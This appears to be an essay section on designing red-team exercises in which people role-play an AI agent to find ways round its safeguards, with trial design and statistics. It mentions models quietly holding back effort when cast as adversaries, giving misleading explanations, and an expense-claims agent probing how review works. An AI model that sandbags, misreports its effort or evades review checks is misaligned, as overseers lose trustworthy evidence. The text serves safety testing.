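The simplest way for a tester to find out what a model can do is to have the model do it. The model has its own abilities, speed and gaps in knowledge, so using it removes most of the difficulties with a human player, except those to do with motives.

A model asked to play a hostile version of itself may not try very hard. The models in the study by Solopova and colleagues leaned towards cooperation, and the older models in the Taiwan game ignored being cast as sociopaths. Payne's models did compete ruthlessly, which suggests that giving the model a goal and an opponent works better than describing a wicked character. But a model with ethical doubts about the exercise might hold back without saying so. Evaluators who assume the model is untrustworthy have little reason to believe it if it says it did its best.

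Wolfe recommends requiring an AI player to record which options it considered each turn and why it rejected them. This record would help testers see what the model had avoided, but the misleading explanations that Mayne and colleagues found are a reason not to rely on it. Testers could also give the part to a closely related model that they trust more.

A human player can help testers check whether the model is trying. If the model fails to get past a safeguard, testers can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling. If a person with the same information and tools then succeeds, using only skills that the model has shown elsewhere, testers can no longer take the model's failure as reassurance that the safeguard works.

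## How to run an exercise and test whether role play helps

A company can try role play before anyone has proved that it works. If it keeps the role players' findings separate from the analysts', it can learn something about the method as well as about its safeguards. The table lists eight steps for the exercise. "Tested" means someone has compared taking the step with not taking it, though always on a different task. "Inferred" means research on a related question supports the step, and "untested" means no comparison appears to exist.

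| Step | Standing | Source of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Write a role brief | Inferred | Experiments in which roles changed people's judgements |
| Study the model's real behaviour before play | Inferred | Experiments on predicting partners and models |
| Have other people analyse the system from outside | Inferred | Comparisons of threat-modelling methods |
| Give the player live opponents | Tested in forecasting | Simulated interaction |
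| Let players who hold back use the third person | Untested | Practitioners' remarks |
| Record the options considered and rejected | Inferred | A negotiation experiment |
| Debrief the players | Tested on teams' later performance | Mostly medical training |
| Have people who did not play score the results blind | Tested in medical trials | Mixed results |

### Preparing the players

The role brief sets out the model's goals, knowledge, abilities and limits. Suppose Ruth will play the AI agent that handles her company's expense claims. Her brief could state that the agent reads every claim, may approve small ones on its own, has only its own notes from earlier conversations, and has never seen the rules for choosing which claims the accounts office reviews. Organisers can easily forget to include what the model knows about the safeguards, because system descriptions usually explain what the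 safeguards do but leave this out.

The wording of the brief probably matters. Armstrong cites a 1961 experiment in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same data but made some of them "cost analysts" and others "market analysts". The two groups' forecasts differed substantially. Calling the model "rogue" may similarly make players act like film villains. Armstrong warns about emotionally charged words and recommends testing the description on someone before using it. Organisers should also set the goals, either deliberately or at random, as in some of the AI games.

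Before playing the agent, Ruth should read records of it at work and predict each decision before she looks at it. This gives the organisers a measure of her understanding that doesn't depend on her confidence. Suppose she gets nine out of twenty right, when always guessing the agent's most common decision would have got twelve. She could still find holes in the safeguards, but nobody should treat her choices as a guide to what the agent would do.

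### During play

Colleagues should play the people who would deal with the model, and the exercise should use real software where the model would. The staging can be cheap. Armstrong cites a study that found few differences between elaborate and simple doctor-patient role plays, and he would rather spend the money on more sessions.

A player who holds back when speaking as "I" could switch to saying "the model would". She might then lose the sense of being in the situation, which may be what makes role play useful, so she could begin in the first person and switch only if she gets stuck.

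At each turn, the player writes down the options she considered, the one she chose and why she rejected the others, as Wolfe recommended for AI players after the NATO wargame. An idea she drops because "the model wouldn't do that" may still point to a real weakness, and an analyst can follow it up.

She should also write down one reason why the model might not do what she has just chosen. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested something similar in *Creating Convergence* (1997), with 49 pairs of business students who played the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same case materials and predicted how much a judge would award. On average, plaintiffs' predictions were $21,783 higher than defendants'. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

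Earlier work by the same researchers found that telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. A written objection may therefore help a player more than a warning about mirror imaging. But the students' bias came from wanting to win, whereas a player may misread a model simply because she doesn't know enough about it.

### Which should come first

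If the same people analyse the system and play the model, whichever they do first is likely to influence the other. For example, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment with the same lawsuit in which some participants learned which side they were on before they read the 27 pages of testimony, and others learned it only just before they negotiated. The researchers expected more disagreement when people knew their side first, because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased judgement later.

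*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment, and people who knew their side first again settled less often. The effect was much smaller than in the original, and one analysis favoured no effect. Where the effect did appear, it came from how people weighed the legal arguments.

A role player is supposed to read the system's documents from the model's side, although such one-sided reading would be a concern for a negotiator. This is a modest argument for giving her the brief before the documents, as Armstrong advises, and for playing before analysing if one person has to do both. If Ruth learned how the accounts office chooses claims for review before she played the agent, she couldn't forget it while playing.

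Doing the analysis first lets the company fix the obvious faults, which analysts can find in a morning, before several people spend a day on role play. But players who have seen the analysts' list may just act it out, and then nobody will know what they would have found on their own.

With enough people, the company can avoid the problem by having two separate groups work at the same time. The groups swap lists once both have handed them in. The role players then try the analysts' ideas using only what the model knows and can do, and the analysts look for other places where the role players' ideas would work. Only the lists from before the swap should count in a comparison of the methods.

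### Debriefing and scoring

Players should write their own account of the session before they discuss it, because people can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they decided. They can then answer the four questions of the after-action review described in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*: what should have happened, what did happen, why the two differed, and what there is to learn. A useful extra question for role players is which ideas depended on something the model couldn't know or do.

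*"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* cites a meta-analysis in which debriefing improved performance by 20 to 25 per cent on average. That is a good reason to debrief a team that will play again, but it doesn't show that debriefing reveals more attacks from the session just finished. A red team may not need a trained facilitator. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a randomised pilot on medical emergencies, teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without one. Some of the gain in both groups may have come from practice.

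The people who score the attacks should not have played and should not know which method produced each attack. Medical trials provide most of the evidence on blind scoring. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that when the outcome was a yes-or-no judgement, assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received made the odds ratio about 36 per cent more favourable to the treatment. In analyses that mixed such judgements with objective outcomes, blinding made almost no difference. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found the direction and size of the bias unpredictable, and *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) describes the research as inconsistent.

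Blind scoring is most useful for ratings of realism or severity, which depend on the scorer's judgment. It matters less when a log shows whether an attack got past a safeguard. A report written in the first person reveals that the attacker used role play, so someone who does no scoring can rewrite every attack as a plain list of steps and shuffle the lists. Two scorers should then work independently, without knowing what the organisers hope to find.

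### A trial with three groups

Following these steps would not show whether the role itself helped. Role players get a brief, and a good brief might improve anyone's search. A trial therefore needs three groups:

| Group | System documents | Role brief | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside analysis | Yes | No | Find ways the safeguards could fail |
| Brief only | Yes | Yes | Find ways the safeguards could fail |
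| Role play | Yes | Yes | You are the model. What do you do? |

Suppose the groups succeed in 30, 42 and 45 per cent of their attempts. Without the middle group, a company would attribute the whole gain of 15 percentage points to role play. The middle group shows that 12 of those points came with the brief and only 3 with the first-person instruction, so the company could use the brief without the role play.

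The brief probably matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and had a language model adapt them to different harms. They gave the adapted instructions to the same automated attacker and collected 20,812 usable attempts against five models. Instructions with examples led to a success rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent for those without. The rate was lower for instructions that defined the harm (15.1 per cent) than for those that didn't (18.7). It was also lower for medium-length instructions (14.9 per cent) than for short (18.0) or long ones (19.2).

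No people took part, and with only five original sets, something else in the instructions that contained the examples could explain their apparent effect. Adding a brief makes instructions longer and more concrete, and either change could alter the results without anyone taking a role. Feffer and colleagues note that the effect of role play in such instructions remains untested. They also reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions for AI testers typically open by assigning a role, while those for people typically open with an objective. Comparing existing human and automated exercises therefore can't isolate the effect of a role either.

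The three groups should differ as little as possible in other ways:

- Every fact in the brief should also appear in the system documents, so that the brief changes how people see the information without adding to it. All three groups need to know the harmful goal.
- Everyone should have the same total time. If reading the brief takes fifteen minutes, the analysts get fifteen more minutes with the documents.
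- Everyone should make the same number of attempts and get replies from the same people and software.
- The organisers can match expertise by giving all testers a short qualifying task and ranking them by score. They then take the testers three at a time from the top and draw lots to send one to each group.

Some people in the brief-only group will start playing the model without being asked. If half of them do, and playing adds 10 points, the trial will show a difference of only about 5. The organisers should keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, but they can check the transcripts to see how often people in the brief-only group played the model. Role players who switched to the third person would also shrink the difference, so they can't have that option in the trial.

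### Estimating what everyone missed

The organisers of a trial could also compare coverage by planting a known number of weaknesses. However, planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones, a problem that *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces back to early work on software testing.

The alternative comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, lets them go and fishes again. If 60 per cent of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 60 per cent of all the fish in the lake.

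Suppose one group of testers finds 24 weaknesses, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Together they know of 24 + 20 − 12 = 32. The first group found 12 of the second group's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the weaknesses, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40. The statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a version that works better with small numbers. Where *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared items, the estimate is

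(*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (25 × 21) / 13 − 1 ≈ 39.

About seven weaknesses would then remain unknown. The first group would have found about 61 per cent of all the weaknesses, the second 51 per cent, and the two together 81 per cent.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If some are easier, both groups tend to find those, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Suppose the system has 60 weaknesses, 15 easy and 45 hard. Each group finds 12 easy ones, and the first group also finds 12 hard ones and the second 8. By chance, they would share about 9.6 easy weaknesses (12 × 12 / 15) and 2.1 hard ones (12 × 8 / 45), or about 12 in all. The lists would have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate would still be 39, but 28 weaknesses would remain unknown instead of 7.

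Software researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts, Eick and colleagues used such estimates in 13 reviews of software plans, but they didn't know how many defects the plans had. Briand and colleagues could check the estimates because professionals at a NASA centre had inspected documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough to rely on, and with three, even one of the better methods was typically more than 27 per cent too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attribute them to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet.

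Capture-recapture methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had typical errors of 5 to 16 per cent with four or five inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended a method of this kind. In a trial, each tester can count as an inspector, so the organisers should keep each tester's list as well as the group's.

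Comparing role play with outside analysis can also make the estimate of total weaknesses too high. If role players are good at finding one kind of weakness and analysts another, their lists will overlap little even when few weaknesses remain to be found. The organisers can check for this by randomly dividing each group in half and comparing the halves' lists. If the lists from halves of the same group overlap far more than the lists from the two groups, the methods are probably finding different things, which is useful to know even if the total remains uncertain.

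### How many people the trial needs

Success rates are simpler to compare, but chance can easily produce a difference between two small groups. Suppose outside analysts succeed in 30 per cent of attempts, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 45 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

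(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160 attempts per group.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person are not, because a skilled tester is likely to succeed more than once. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. *m* is the number of attempts per person, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar one person's attempts are. With four attempts each and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs 160 × 1.9 = 304 attempts per group, or 76 people per group and 228 in all.

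The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and a small pilot should measure it. The trial needs 52 people per group if the correlation is 0.1 and 100 if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, asking each person for ten attempts would reduce the number of people only from 76 to 60 per group, and no number of attempts would reduce it below 48 (160 × 0.3).

The organisers also want to make two comparisons: analysis against the brief alone, and the brief alone against role play. Making two comparisons raises the risk that at least one shows a difference by chance. If they halve the accepted risk for each comparison to 2.5 per cent, they need about 93 people per group.

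Even that might not show whether the first person helps. In the invented results, the role added only 3 points to the brief's 42 per cent. Detecting a difference that small would take about 2,000 people per group. With 76 per group, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so the organisers could rule out a gain of 20 points but not tell a small benefit from none.

An exercise needs fewer testers if each one uses both methods, on different systems and in random order. Differences in skill between testers then largely cancel out. If a tester's advantage is the same with both methods and nothing carries over from one to the other, about 28 people making four attempts with each method would be enough to detect the rise from 30 to 45 per cent (160 × 0.7 / 4). The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who role-played the model in the morning may still think as the model in the afternoon.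 Random order would at least let the organisers check for this, which they couldn't if everyone used the methods in the same order, as the practitioners studied by Deng and colleagues did.

Separate groups are safer, but few companies have 228 people who test AI systems. Six companies with 38 testers each could run the trial together if they agreed on the brief and the scoring, and each randomly assigned its own testers to the groups. Testing several systems would also make the result more useful, since a trial on one system might only show which method suits that system.
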